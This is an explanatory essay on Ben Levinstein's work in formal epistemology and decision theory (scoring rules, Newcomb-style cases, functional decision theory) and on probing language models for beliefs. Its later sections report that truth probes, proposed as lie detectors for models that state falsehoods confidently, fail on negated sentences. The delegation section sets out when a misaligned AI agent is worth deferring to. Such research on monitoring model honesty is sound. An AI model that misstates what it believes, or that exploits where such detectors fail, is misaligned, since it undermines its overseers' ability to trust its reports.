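# Benjamin Levinstein on decision theory and whether language models have beliefs

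## Who is Ben Levinstein, and what background does his work assume?

Benjamin (Ben) Levinstein is a philosopher who works on formal epistemology, which uses probability theory to study what it is reasonable to believe, and on decision theory, which studies what it is reasonable to do. He and Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, argued for functional decision theory, a rival to the two standard accounts of rational choice. He and the philosopher Daniel Herrmann have asked whether language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have beliefs, and how anyone could measure those beliefs. His work assumes some probability, some decision theory and a rough idea of how language models work.

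Levinstein's *Curriculum Vitæ* (2023) outlines his academic career. He completed his PhD at Rutgers University in 2013, then spent two years as a postdoctoral researcher at the University of Bristol, a year at the Future of Humanity Institute (an Oxford centre that studied large-scale risks to humanity), and another year at Rutgers. In 2017 he joined the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, whose directory lists him as an associate professor. Herrmann, Qian and colleagues' *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (December 2025) lists his affiliations as Illinois and Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. In March 2026 the philosophy blog Leiter Reports reported, in *Levinstein from Illinois/Urbana to Anthropic (!)*, that he had been on leave at Anthropic and would leave Illinois that autumn to continue there. His profile on PhilPeople, a directory of philosophers,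 also lists Anthropic. None of these sources describes his job at the company.

He was interested in AI years before the move. In an interview for Winans's *Studying the decisions of artificial intelligence* (2022), he compared a person making up their mind to a computer: "You can kind of think of yourself as implementing a decision procedure". The difference, he said, is that people often cannot explain why a computer decided as it did. His example was COMPAS, a program that some US courts used to estimate whether an offender would commit another crime. He argued that judging whether such a program is fair depends partly on its "nuts and bolts", so philosophers should learn some computer science. He had a Mellon Foundation fellowship to learn it himself. An undated University of Illinois profile from his time as an assistant professor calls him a proponent of "accuracy first" epistemology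 and, "on some days", of functional decision theory.

### Credence and accuracy

A credence is a degree of confidence in a claim, expressed as a probability from 0 to 1, such as 0.7 that it will rain tomorrow. Accuracy-first epistemology is the view that credences are good fundamentally because they are close to the truth, and that people should follow every other rule for belief because doing so helps them get closer. Levinstein and Jason Konek, in *The Foundations of Epistemic Decision Theory* (2019), list some of the rules that this view has to justify in terms of accuracy. Probabilism requires credences to obey the laws of probability, conditionalization is a rule for revising credences when evidence arrives, and the Principal Principle requires people to match their credences to the objective chances when they know them.

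To argue this way one needs a measure of closeness. The most common is the Brier score, which squares the gap between the credence and the truth, counting a true claim as 1 and a false one as 0. Lower is better. Suppose your credence in rain is 0.7 and you report some number r to a forecaster who will score you. You expect rain with probability 0.7, so your expected penalty is

0.7 × (1 − r)² + 0.3 × r².

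If your credence is 0.7, reporting 0.7 gives an expected penalty of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Reporting 1, which claims certainty, gives 0.30. In general, the expected penalty for reporting r is 0.21 + (r − 0.7)², so it grows with the square of the distance between your report and your credence. That makes the Brier score a strictly proper scoring rule, meaning that you expect to do best only by reporting your actual credence. Many natural-looking measures are not strictly proper. If the penalty were the unsquared gap between report and truth, reporting 0.7 would give an expected penalty of 0.42 and reporting 1 only 0.30, so people trying to minimize their penalty would round their credences to 0 or 1, whichever is nearer.

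The same score yields an argument for probabilism, along lines that the philosopher James Joyce developed in 1998. A forecaster with credence 0.7 in rain and 0.5 in no rain, which add up to 1.2, gets a total penalty of 0.09 + 0.25 = 0.34 if it rains and 0.49 + 0.25 = 0.74 if it stays dry. With credences of 0.6 and 0.4, her penalties would be 0.32 and 0.72. The second pair is more accurate either way, and she can work that out without knowing whether it will rain. Under the Brier score, credences have a rival that is more accurate in every case exactly when they violate the laws of probability.

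Levinstein defends this programme but has also found problems in it. In *Leitgeb and Pettigrew on Accuracy and Updating* (2012), he examined a proof that anyone who minimises expected Brier penalties must, in certain cases, abandon a standard rule for revising credences on uncertain evidence. He thought the replacement rule was irrational and concluded that the Brier score was the wrong measure of inaccuracy. *An Objection of Varying Importance to Epistemic Utility Theory* (2019) raises a different problem. Some claims matter more than others, and how much a claim matters can depend on whether it is true. If the Brier penalty for a rain forecast is doubled when it rains, a forecaster with credence 0.7 in rain minimises her expected penalty by reporting about 0.82, so the score is no longer proper.

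### From accuracy to good decisions

In *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility* (2017), Levinstein explains why anyone should care about squared gaps by using expected utility, the central quantity of decision theory. A utility is a number for how good the chooser considers an outcome. The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The standard advice is to choose the act with the highest expected utility.

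A ticket pays $1 if it rains and costs x, which is between 0 and 1. Someone who values money in proportion to its amount should buy the ticket when her credence in rain, c, is above x. Suppose she doesn't know the price in advance, and it is equally likely to fall anywhere in that range. If it rains, her average loss is (1 − c)²/2, because she will have turned down every ticket priced above c. If it stays dry, her average loss is c²/2, because she will have bought every ticket priced below c. These losses are half the Brier penalties. Levinstein used a theorem by the statistician Mark Schervish that generalises this result. In the general case, a practically rational person will measure the expected loss from her credences with a strictly proper scoring rule, and the right rule for her depends on the decisions she expects to face. The Brier score suits someone who thinks all prices are equally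 likely, while a doctor who mostly faces choices near one threshold should use a different rule.

Levinstein has since applied this link to AI. Herrmann and colleagues, with Levinstein among them, ask when a person should hand decisions to a system that knows more than she does but wants something different. One of their examples has Alice deciding whether to open a box that holds −5, 3 or 8, each equally likely. Opening is worth 2 on average, so she opens. Bob can rule out one of the two values that the box does not hold. If he shared Alice's values, letting him choose would raise her average to 2.33. But Bob is misaligned: half the time he values an opened box at 4 more than Alice does, and half the time at 3 less. He then opens some boxes he should leave shut and leaves some good ones, her average falls to about 1.92, and she does better to decide for herself. (The paper prints a much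 wider gap, because its sum leaves out two of the six profitable openings in its own appendix. The verdict stands, narrowly.)

Their general result is stricter. Someone willing to delegate every decision in a rich enough range to an agent must be disposed to adopt the agent's preferences on learning what it believes and wants. Few systems will meet that condition. Delegating one particular kind of task requires much less, and a badly aligned agent can be worth using if it is accurate enough or can reach better options than the person. The mathematics assumes that both parties maximise expected utility, which they concede is rarely true in practice, least of all for neural networks. Levinstein did most of his share of the research as an Illinois faculty member, so there is no reason to read it as company policy.

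### Evidential and causal decision theory

In the earlier example, buying the ticket has no bearing on the weather, so there is only one probability of rain to use. But performing some acts is evidence about how the world already is, and decision theorists disagree about whether that evidence should count in deciding what to do.

Evidential decision theory (EDT) says it should. It tells you to choose the act that is the best indication of a good outcome, and it scores an act a by

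V(a) = Σ P(s | a) × U(a, s),

where the sum runs over the possible states of the world s, U(a, s) is the utility of doing a in state s, and P(s | a) is the probability of s given that you do a. Causal decision theory (CDT) tells you to choose the act that can be expected to cause the best outcome. Its formula differs in one place:

V(a) = Σ P(s | do(a)) × U(a, s).

The notation do(a) comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. It means setting the act from outside without changing anything that came before it. For example, the probability of a storm is high given a low barometer reading, but pushing the needle down with a finger doesn't change that probability.

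The two formulas give different answers in Newcomb's problem. You face a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box, and you may take either the opaque box alone or both boxes. A predictor has already guessed which you will do. If it predicted that you would take only the opaque box, it put $1,000,000 inside; otherwise it left that box empty. Whichever you choose, the guess is right 99 per cent of the time. Utility is measured in dollars.

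Taking one box is strong evidence that the million is there, so EDT assigns that choice an expected value of 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. Taking both boxes is strong evidence that the million is absent, so EDT assigns that choice 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000. EDT therefore recommends taking one box.

The money is already in the opaque box or it isn't, and your choice can't change that. CDT therefore uses the same probability q that the box is full under do(one box) and do(two boxes). Taking one box has an expected payoff of $1,000,000 × q, and taking both has an expected payoff of $1,000,000 × q + $1,000. Taking both is $1,000 better whatever the value of q and whatever the opaque box contains.

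People who take one box point out that they nearly always leave rich. People who take both reply that a friend who could see into the opaque box would tell you to take both, and that the predictor has chosen to reward a foolish choice. *Tickles, Iteration, and Habits* (2026), a paper on Levinstein's PhilPeople page, assigns the standard verdicts to the two theories only "at first pass", because concrete versions of the puzzle have complicating features. A "tickle" is an inclination that the chooser notices before acting. If the predictor relied on that same inclination, you can already infer what is probably in the box from noticing it. The act then adds no further evidence, and EDT may recommend both boxes too. Under functional decision theory, you choose as if you were setting the output of your decision procedure wherever anyone runs or predicts it. This theory recommends one box in the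 case above, but for a different reason than EDT.

### What happens inside a language model

The other half of Levinstein's work assumes some knowledge of how a language model works. *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann 2023) uses the phrase "Mike Trout plays for the" to explain the kind of model that powers ChatGPT. The program first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and converts each token into a long list of numbers. These lists then pass through a series of layers, of which a large model has dozens. Each layer recomputes the list for every token from that token's current numbers and those of the tokens before it, so the numbers for "plays" can depend on "Mike" and "Trout" but not on "for". After the last layer, the model uses the final token's list to assign a probability to every token that might come next, and "Angels",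 Trout's baseball team, should get a high one. To write text, the program picks a likely token, adds it to the end and runs again. The lists of numbers are the model's activations, though Levinstein and Herrmann often call them embeddings.

The model learns to do these calculations through training, without anyone writing the rules by hand. It first learns to predict each next token in ordinary text, as an algorithm slightly adjusts its parameters to make the actual next token more probable. Later training favours answers that people rate highly. People can inspect every number in the resulting system, but the numbers have no obvious meaning to them.

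A probe is a small separate model that researchers use to try to read a language model's beliefs from its activations. It receives some of the activations but never the text. In the simplest method, a researcher feeds the language model many statements known to be true or false and records the activations at the last word of each, usually from a late layer. The researcher uses the last word because it is the only one that has received information from the whole statement, as "round" has in "The earth is round". The researcher then adjusts the probe until its output is near 1 for the true statements and near 0 for the false ones. Given a new statement, the probe returns a number between 0 and 1, which researchers hope is the language model's own credence.

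### Belief as a guide to action

That hope depends on a view of what a credence is, and Levinstein takes his from decision theory. Since Frank Ramsey in the 1920s, decision theorists have treated belief as a state that, together with desire, guides an agent's actions. Ramsey and later Leonard Savage proved that if a person's preferences among bets and other options are consistent enough, one can infer from them the credences and utilities that would explain her choices. She need not be able to report those credences. In *Decision Theory without Luminosity* (2023), Levinstein and Yoaav Isaacs start from the premise that people are imperfect judges of their own credences.

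Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, consider how these methods would apply to a machine. A researcher can learn which of two claims a person thinks is more likely by letting her choose between a dollar if the first is true and a dollar if the second is true. To learn her exact credence, the researcher can pay her by the Brier score. If she announces x, she gets $1 − (1 − x)² if the claim is true and $1 − x² if it is false. With a credence of 0.7, she expects 79 cents if she announces 0.7 and 70 cents if she announces 1. A language model cannot collect the money, and it is unclear whether it would care about it. Herrmann and Levinstein also thought that models did too little for anyone to infer their beliefs from behaviour alone, since they only produced text and did not plan far ahead. That description fits the chatbots of 2024 better than the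 agents of 2026, which carry out long tasks and so provide much more behaviour to study.

Unlike people who study humans, researchers who study language models can read and change every activation and watch what happens to the output. So Herrmann and Levinstein propose to look inside the model for a state that marks sentences as true or false, or as more or less probable. They keep the old requirement that belief must guide action as one of their four criteria for a belief-like state. If a probe finds numbers that track the truth perfectly, but the model never uses them to decide what to write, the probe has not found the model's beliefs.

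## Does functional decision theory succeed where its rivals fail?

Newcomb's problem is a poor test of the rival theories because people disagree about the right answer. In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Levinstein and Soares (2020) looked for cases in which they expected nearly everyone to agree that EDT or CDT goes wrong. They argued that functional decision theory (FDT) gets all of these cases right. A preprint of the paper called the cases "fatal" to both older theories, but that word does not appear in the published abstract. Soares had already set out FDT in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017) with Eliezer Yudkowsky, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and the theory's best-known critics target that version.

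### Paying for good news

XOR Blackmail, the case against EDT, concerns a homeowner who hears a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and accurate predictor finds out whether the rumour is true and predicts whether she would pay $1,000 if she received a certain letter. He sends the letter only if either the house has no termites and she will pay, or it has termites and she will not. She receives the letter, which explains this rule.

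If she pays, she can infer that the house is sound, so EDT values paying at −$1,000. If she refuses, she can infer that it has termites, so EDT values refusing at −$1,000,000 and recommends paying. But paying doesn't affect whether she has termites, so it leaves her $1,000 worse off either way. Suppose there are 100 homeowners, and ten of them have termites whether or not they would pay. If all 100 would pay, the predictor writes to the 90 with sound houses and collects $90,000, but if all would refuse, he writes to the other ten and collects nothing.

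Under CDT, the agent refuses to pay because paying can't cause the house to be sound. Levinstein and Soares preferred this case to older medical examples partly because they think the tickle defense, which might work for EDT in Newcomb's problem, can't work here.

### Running from Death

The main case against CDT adapts a story by the philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper. You are in Damascus when Death tells you he is coming for you tomorrow. Yesterday he predicted where you would be, he is never wrong, and he can't change his plans. You can stay, or pay $1 to flee to Aleppo. Surviving is worth $1,000 to you.

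Let p be your credence that you will stay. Since Death predicts perfectly, p is also your credence that he will be in Damascus. CDT treats his location as something your act can't change, so it values staying at 1,000 × (1 − p) and fleeing at 1,000 × p − 1. If p is 0.9, staying is worth 100 and fleeing 899. But as you become more inclined to flee, you should increasingly expect Death in Aleppo, so staying looks better. In Joyce's version of CDT, you revise p until the two options are equally good, at p = 0.5005, and Joyce then permits either. Levinstein and Soares object that you may end up paying a dollar to reach a city where you know you will die.

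Random Coin, a case from the philosopher Arif Ahmed, strengthens the complaint. Fleeing is now free, and you can buy a coin for $1. Death can predict whether you will buy it but not how it will land. If you let the coin choose your city, you have an even chance of surviving, and if you don't buy it, you are certain to die. CDT values buying at 0.5 × 1,000 − 1 = 499. If p is the probability that Death is in your current city, CDT values staying at 1,000 × (1 − p) and fleeing at 1,000 × p. Those two values add up to 1,000, so at least one is 500 or more, and CDT never ranks the coin first. According to a footnote in the preprint, another version of CDT might buy it.

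Wolfgang Schwarz suggests how in *Dicing with death*, a blog post about Ahmed's case. Someone who ends her deliberation undecided needs something to break the tie. If Death can't predict the tie-break either, she has an even chance of surviving without spending the dollar, and CDT does better than EDT. CDT has a problem only if Death can predict the tie-break but not the coin. Then a person who is undecided between the cities knows she will die, so remaining undecided is no longer stable. Buying the coin isn't stable either: once she is sure she will buy it, she thinks she could go straight to Aleppo with the same chance of survival and keep her dollar. Schwarz says that CDT might give no answer here. Alternatively, it could rank the unstable options by their expected utility, which would put buying the coin first. This gives the intuitive answer but requires an extra rule.

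Levinstein and Soares's own case, Death on Olympus, is harder to escape. You can stay in Damascus, go to Aleppo for free, or pay $1,001 to climb Mount Olympus. Escaping Death is worth $1,000. If you die on Olympus, you get to talk to the gods first, which is worth $1,501. Your net payoffs are:

| Your choice | Death in Aleppo | Death in Damascus | Death on Olympus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aleppo | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
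| Damascus | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Olympus | −1 | −1 | 500 |

Either city has a higher payoff than climbing Olympus wherever Death is, so every standard version of CDT rules out the climb. But Death always goes where you go, so the payoffs you can expect are 0 in Aleppo, 0 in Damascus and 500 on Olympus.

A committed two-boxer can answer as she does in Newcomb's problem: Death has already chosen his destination, and the climber would have done better in either city. So the case is unlikely to convert her, but it leaves her in a more awkward position than Newcomb's problem does. She can decide to take both boxes and be content with that decision, but if she settles on Aleppo, she immediately has reason to prefer Damascus.

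### Choosing the output of an algorithm

Levinstein and Soares think CDT goes wrong because it leaves out subjunctive dependence, which holds between two things when they would vary together because both reflect the output of the same function. Suppose you play a prisoner's dilemma against a psychological twin. Each of you does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but you both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. A CDT agent defects because her choice doesn't cause her twin's, while an FDT agent cooperates because if her decision procedure returned "defect", her twin's would too.

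The formula is CDT's with a different intervention:

V(a) = Σ P(s | do(FDT(P, G) = a)) × U(a, s).

FDT(P, G) is the chooser's decision procedure, given her probabilities P and a graph G of dependencies, including logical ones. Under CDT, she imagines changing her act while the earlier prediction stays the same. Under FDT, she imagines changing the procedure's output, which changes both her act and any prediction that reflects it.

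In Death in Damascus, setting the decision procedure's output to "stay" puts both you and Death in Damascus, for a payoff of 0. Setting it to "flee" puts you both in Aleppo, for a payoff of −1, so an FDT agent stays. If the random coin is available, the agent buys it, because it is worth 499, compared with 0 for staying. If Olympus is available, the agent climbs it, for a payoff of 500. In XOR Blackmail, the agent refuses to pay, because the procedure affects whether the letter comes but not whether there are termites. In Newcomb's problem, the agent takes one box, because setting the output to "one box" makes it 99 per cent likely that the million is there. The agent would take both if the predictor went only by eye colour, which doesn't depend on anyone's decision procedure.

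Joyce's Murder Lesion looks like a counterexample. Shooting at a tyrant is worth 10 if you hit him and −30 if you miss, and holding fire is worth 0. A fifth of the population has a brain lesion that makes people much more likely to shoot but also makes their hands shake, so they always miss. Suppose the link is so strong that nearly everyone who shoots has the lesion. CDT then has you shoot with a probability of about one in four, for an average payoff of −7.5. FDT seems to do no better, since your decision procedure didn't cause the lesion.

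*Cheating Death in Damascus* replies that the story is incomplete. FDT is a fixed function of its inputs, so a lesion can't alter its advice. The lesion must affect behaviour in some other way, perhaps by making some people shoot or hold fire regardless of the advice. In the version that Levinstein and Soares work through, people with and without the lesion are equally likely to follow FDT. Among those who follow it, the chance of having the lesion is still 20 per cent, so shooting is worth 0.2 × (−30) + 0.8 × 10 = 2 on average, and FDT recommends it. Levinstein and Soares concede that people who shoot may still do worse overall than people who don't, but they attribute this to factors outside FDT's control, much as two-boxers explain their own poor results.

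### Supposing the impossible

To use the formula, an agent has to consider what would happen if a function had a different output. But a function's output is a mathematical fact. If FDT returns "one box" for some input, supposing that it returns "two boxes" is like supposing that 7 + 5 = 13. Levinstein and Soares admit that nobody has a full theory of these suppositions, known as logical counterfactuals. They also lack a theory of how similar two algorithms must be for their outputs to vary together. They say that FDT needs both theories, but think the answers are clear in the cases they discuss.

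Schwarz refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal and recommended major revisions. After the editors rejected it, he published his comments in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018). He pointed out that in ordinary mathematics, anything follows from a false supposition. FDT recommends taking one box in Newcomb's problem, so if we suppose that it recommends two, it follows that the opaque box is empty, but also that it contains a million dollars and a round square. He doubted that probabilities revised on such a supposition would still obey the laws of probability. He also asked what we may hold fixed when we suppose that FDT gives a different answer to one problem, and whether it would still give the same answers to all the others.

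Kocurek, in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, thinks this problem is solvable. He favours CDT but grants FDT's verdicts for the sake of argument. "My decision algorithm" can mean one particular function or whichever function I happen to use. On the second reading, I only have to suppose that I use an algorithm that takes two boxes, which is possible, and FDT still gives its usual verdict in Newcomb's problem. The supposition is impossible only for an agent that is certain which function it runs. Few humans are, but an AI that can read its own code might be. For such agents, Kocurek proposes treating an impossible supposition as a temporary change in what the agent's words mean, which leaves the theorist's own logic, and so the laws of probability, unchanged. He leaves open which changes of meaning are reasonable.

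Even on Kocurek's easier reading, FDT needs an account of which predictions would change along with the algorithm. The philosopher William MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, argues that there is often no fact about this. He imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign wherever ours shows none, and none wherever ours shows one. Whether the two calculators run the same algorithm depends on whether the sign's meaning is also reversed there, and nothing in the machinery determines that.

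If we instead call two algorithms linked when their outputs are correlated, FDT becomes a form of EDT, as the blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) points out in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*. Suppose a gene is correlated with taking two boxes, and the predictor checks only for the gene. FDT would then recommend taking one box because doing so is evidence that you lack the gene.

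*Pragmatic FDT, and predictors as game theory* (2026) responds with a narrower theory. An agent treats another process as linked to its own decisions only if it can construct a translation between that process's inputs and outputs and its own, test it, and gain by acting on it. Otherwise it follows CDT. The two calculators are equivalent because adding or removing a minus sign turns one's answers into the other's. The theory avoids logical counterfactuals, but what an agent should do depends on which links the agent is clever enough to find.

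The gap affects one of Levinstein and Soares's own cases. In a puzzle by the philosopher Andy Egan, you can press a button that kills all psychopaths, but you are fairly sure that only a psychopath would press it. Levinstein and Soares say FDT would not press it, because part of being a psychopath is being disposed to make choices like this one. In a footnote, they allow that one could instead treat psychopathy like the lesion, as something that bypasses the decision procedure. FDT would then ignore the correlation and might press the button.

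### Accepting a known loss

MacAskill's other main objection would stand even if someone filled these gaps. Under his principle of Guaranteed Payoffs, if you know exactly what each act will bring, you should choose the act that brings the most. In his example, you must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a bomb that will burn you to death if you take it, and Right is empty but costs $100 to take. A predictor who errs once in a trillion trillion times put the bomb in Left because she predicted that you would take Right, and she told you this in a note. You will never meet another predictor.

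FDT recommends taking Left. If your procedure returned "Left", the predictor would almost certainly have foreseen it and not planted the bomb, and you would save $100. Judged before the prediction, this is a good policy unless burning to death is worse than losing $10²⁶. But you are choosing after the prediction, with the bomb already in front of you.

Defenders of FDT reply that Guaranteed Payoffs also forbids some attractive bets. Suppose a reliable predictor offers you a bet on a fair coin. If you win, he gives you $2, but only if he predicts that you would have paid him $1 if you had lost. If you lose, paying gains you nothing, so under the principle you should keep your dollar. But people who would keep it average nothing, because they never collect when they win, while people who would pay average 50 cents a bet. This is a better defence than comparing someone who takes Left to a passenger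 on a plane that crashed, because the passenger didn't know about the crash when she boarded.

MacAskill can accept the arithmetic. He suggests using CDT to assess acts and dispositions separately, so it may be best to be someone who pays even though each payment is a mistake. *Pragmatic FDT* describes the disagreement in similar terms. A company that never pays ransoms will attract fewer attacks, but an attacker who misjudges it may still destroy its data. FDT's critics judge the decision in that unlucky case, while its defenders judge the policy. More thought experiments are unlikely to settle which of the two a theory of rational choice should evaluate.

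MacAskill wrote mainly about Yudkowsky and Soares, who defend taking one box even when both boxes are transparent and the chooser can see the million. Levinstein and Soares include no case where the chooser knows exactly what each act will bring. But their homeowner reasons about whether her answer affects the arrival of a letter she already has, so the objection probably applies to their version of the theory too.

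### Which agents do better?

Levinstein and Soares, like Yudkowsky and Soares, say that agents who follow FDT "outperform" those who follow rival theories. Schwarz replied that this depends on what one compares. FDT agents may face blackmail less often because they refuse to pay. But among agents who are being blackmailed, a CDT agent who pays $1 to avoid ruin does far better than an FDT agent who refuses. Schwarz also described a man who knows that having children would make him miserable and thinks his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT agents chose not to have children, the man would probably not exist, so if he follows FDT, he has children and is miserable. A reader answered that the story leads to contradictions if father and son must choose alike. Schwarz replied that he had meant only that they would probably choose alike.

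Yudkowsky and Soares limit their claim to "fair" problems, in which the outcome depends only on how the agent behaves, or would behave, in that problem. Schwarz answered that a CDT defender won't count Newcomb's problem as fair, since the payoff also depends on what is already in the box. He later devised Newcomb's Revenge, in which people disposed to take two boxes do better, and he sees no reason to call it less fair than the original.

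Isaacs and Levinstein (2024) later made a related point in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, saying that any sensible decision theory does best by its own standard of success. The way to argue against a theory is to find a case that makes its standard look foolish, and they think Newcomb's problem isn't such a case for EDT. The philosopher David Lewis had objected that EDT recommends managing the news, like an ostrich with its head in the sand. But FDT also recommends taking one box, and not because the choice is good news, so taking one box can't be what makes EDT ostrich-like.

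Their replacement case needs no predictor. John's captors toss a fair coin and will torture him if it lands tails. In each of two rounds, he sees a red or green light. The light is red with probability 0.9 if the coin landed tails and 0.1 if it landed heads. Whenever he sees red, he may pay $1 to make any later light red regardless of the coin. After each round, his captors erase his memory of it. He is looking at a red light now, doesn't know which round it is, and is sure that he makes the same choice every time he sees red.

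If John doesn't pay, the red light makes him 90 per cent confident that he will be tortured. If he does pay, the light might be one he rigged earlier, so it is weaker evidence. In the version for which Isaacs and Levinstein give exact figures, his confidence drops to about 87 per cent. That version also varies the brightness of the lights, to get around a minority view about evidence on which paying would make no difference. Under EDT, he should pay if torture is bad enough, even though the captors torture people who choose to pay just as often as those who don't. Under both CDT and FDT, he should keep the dollar. The case therefore strengthens the argument against EDT but gives no reason to prefer FDT to CDT. Isaacs and Levinstein take no position on FDT's overall merits.

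Easwaran, Levinstein and Shear (2026), in *Tickles, iteration, and habits*, compare all three theories on several variations of Newcomb's problem. According to their abstract on PhilPeople, FDT recommends one box in some versions and two in others. Repetition can change the verdicts. If the predictor goes by your record, taking one box today can cause her to fill the box tomorrow, which gives you a reason to take one box even under CDT. Habits raise the question of similarity again. A predictor who knows only your habits isn't running your decision procedure, so defenders of FDT need to explain whether her prediction depends on that procedure.

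Levinstein seems only loosely committed to FDT, judging by the "on some days" in his old University of Illinois profile. In June 2026 Bentham's Bulldog counted him as the only academic decision theorist who accepted the theory, then corrected the post, without quoting him, to say that he doesn't.

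## Can a probe read what a language model believes?

Levinstein's work on language models began with the problem that they often state falsehoods with great confidence. Asking a model whether it believes what it wrote doesn't help much, because it can give a plausible answer without consulting any internal record. A probe that read beliefs directly from the model's activations would avoid this difficulty and could serve as a lie detector. By 2023 two teams had reported promising probes. Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt both kinds on LLaMA 30b, a Meta model with 33 billion parameters and 60 layers, and concluded that neither worked. They posted their results in June 2023, and *Philosophical Studies* published the final version in July 2025.

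### Probes trained on labelled sentences

Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell had collected about 6,000 statements, labelled true or false, on six topics: animals, cities, companies, chemical elements, scientific facts and inventions. For example, "Tripoli is a city in Libya" is labelled true, and "Alan Turing invented the power loom" is labelled false. They trained each probe on five topics and tested it on the sixth. A probe that had only learned something specific to its training topics would fail on the sixth, so success would suggest that it had found a general mark of truth in the activations.

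Levinstein and Herrmann added a seventh topic, capitals, and probed layers 52, 56 and 60. The method again seemed to work, with accuracy on the unseen topic between 69 and 97 per cent. The highest figures were for capitals, which overlap heavily with cities. They then tested the probes on negated sentences, changing "The earth orbits the sun" to "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". About half of the negated sentences were true, so guessing would score about 50 per cent.

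| Topic and layer | Original sentences | Negated sentences | Negated sentences, after extra training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts, layer 60 | 0.826 | 0.408 | 0.526 |
| Facts, layer 56 | 0.821 | 0.373 | 0.568 |
| Facts, layer 52 | 0.810 | 0.373 | 0.601 |
| Companies, layer 60 | 0.722 | 0.555 | 0.567 |
| Companies, layer 56 | 0.766 | 0.460 | 0.629 |
| Companies, layer 52 | 0.742 | 0.431 | 0.596 |

At the last layer, accuracy on scientific facts fell from 0.826 on the original statements to 0.408 on their negations, which is worse than guessing. If the word "not" had simply had no effect, the probe would have been wrong about the negations roughly as often as it was right about the originals, and its accuracy would have been about 0.17 rather than 0.408.

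Levinstein and Herrmann did the extra training on the un-negated facts with their labels, along with 550 labelled negations about companies. Accuracy on negated facts at the last layer rose only to 0.526. They concluded that the original probes had probably found something that correlates with truth in simple affirmative sentences but not elsewhere. The extra training may have helped less than it seems to, though, because a probe that has learned to classify "The earth orbits the sun" as true may lean towards classifying the nearly identical "The earth doesn't orbit the sun" as true too.

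### Probes trained on consistency

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, trained a probe without labels. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), uses pairs made up of a sentence and its negation. Exactly one of the two is true, so credences in them should add up to 1. Burns and colleagues thought few other features inside a language model would be consistent in this way.

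Let p⁺ be the probe's output for the sentence and p⁻ its output for the negation. Training minimises the sum of two penalties, averaged over all the pairs:

consistency loss = (1 − p⁺ − p⁻)²

confidence loss = min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The confidence loss is there because a probe could otherwise satisfy the consistency condition by returning 0.5 for everything.

For the sentences "The earth is flat" and "The earth is not flat", a probe that returns 0.5 for both has a total loss of 0 + 0.25 = 0.25. Returning 0.9 and 0.8 is inconsistent, and the loss is 0.49 + 0.64 = 1.13. Returning 0.1 and 0.9 gives a loss of 0.01, but so does returning 0.9 and 0.1, which would mean that the earth is flat. The loss does not depend on which sentence is true, so researchers must decide afterwards which end of the scale means "true". Since they can always reverse a probe that is mostly wrong, the lowest possible accuracy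 is 50 per cent.

Burns and colleagues reported accuracy above 80 per cent on many datasets, slightly better than the models' own answers. Levinstein and Herrmann pointed out that accuracy was only 62.1 per cent for GPT-J, the one model in the study with the same basic design as ChatGPT.

On LLaMA 30b, they trained CCS probes on pairs of sentences about facts and companies. The probes achieved very low losses, between 0.003 and 0.013 in the runs they report in detail, but their accuracy ranged from 0.50 to 0.57. The last-layer probe had learned to detect negation rather than truth. Its output averaged 0.968 for un-negated sentences and 0.035 for negated ones, but about half the sentences in each group were true, so a probe for truth would have averaged about 0.5 in both. At layer 52 the averages were 0.389 and 0.601, so that probe had found some other pattern, but it was no better at telling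 true from false.

Burns and colleagues foresaw this problem. Before training, they subtracted the average of each group of activations and divided by the group's spread, to hide which sentences contained a negation. A linear probe only takes a weighted sum of the activations, so once the averages are equal, it can't completely separate negated sentences from un-negated ones. A small neural network can still use any remaining differences. In *Still no Lie Detector for LLMs*, a shorter online version of the paper, Levinstein and Herrmann say that the precaution failed only for their neural-network probes. But their linear probes reached just 53 to 56 per cent accuracy, also with very low losses.

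### Properties that look like truth

Better engineering might have fixed these results. Levinstein and Herrmann also gave reasons to expect trouble from any probe trained in either way.

To train a probe on labels, researchers need sentences that the model could know about and that they can label with confidence. That excludes "France is hexagonal", claims about what a higher minimum wage would do to unemployment, and most of what people argue about. In the remaining sentences, truth coincides with many other properties, so a probe that had learned to recognise "true and commonly believed", "true and easy to verify online" or "accepted by the scientific community" would do just as well on the test as one that recognised truth. The difference would appear only on sentences whose truth researchers don't already know, which are the ones they want the probe for. Mistakes in the labels add to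 the problem. Azaria and Mitchell's scientific facts include the claim that humans have five senses, which is doubtful but widely believed. If the claim is labelled "true", a probe for common belief will match the label.

CCS doesn't need labels, so it can use a wider range of sentences, but consistency doesn't single out truth either. For any sentence x and any property P that it might have,

Pr(x and P) + Pr(not-x or not-P) = 1,

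because the second claim is the negation of the first. Let x be an obscure fact and P the property of being commonly believed. Suppose the probability that x is both true and commonly believed is 0.1. Then the probability that it is false or not commonly believed is 0.9. A probe that returned these two numbers for x and its negation would have no consistency loss, although x is true.

Such a probe has to treat a sentence and its negation differently. If it checked whether each was both true and commonly believed, both outputs could be low and add up to less than 1. But the experiments had already shown that a probe can detect which sentence contains the negation. Requiring the outputs to obey all the laws of probability would rule out some candidates but not others. For example, a probe that tracked the credences of a perfectly coherent person would still qualify, however wrong that person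 was.

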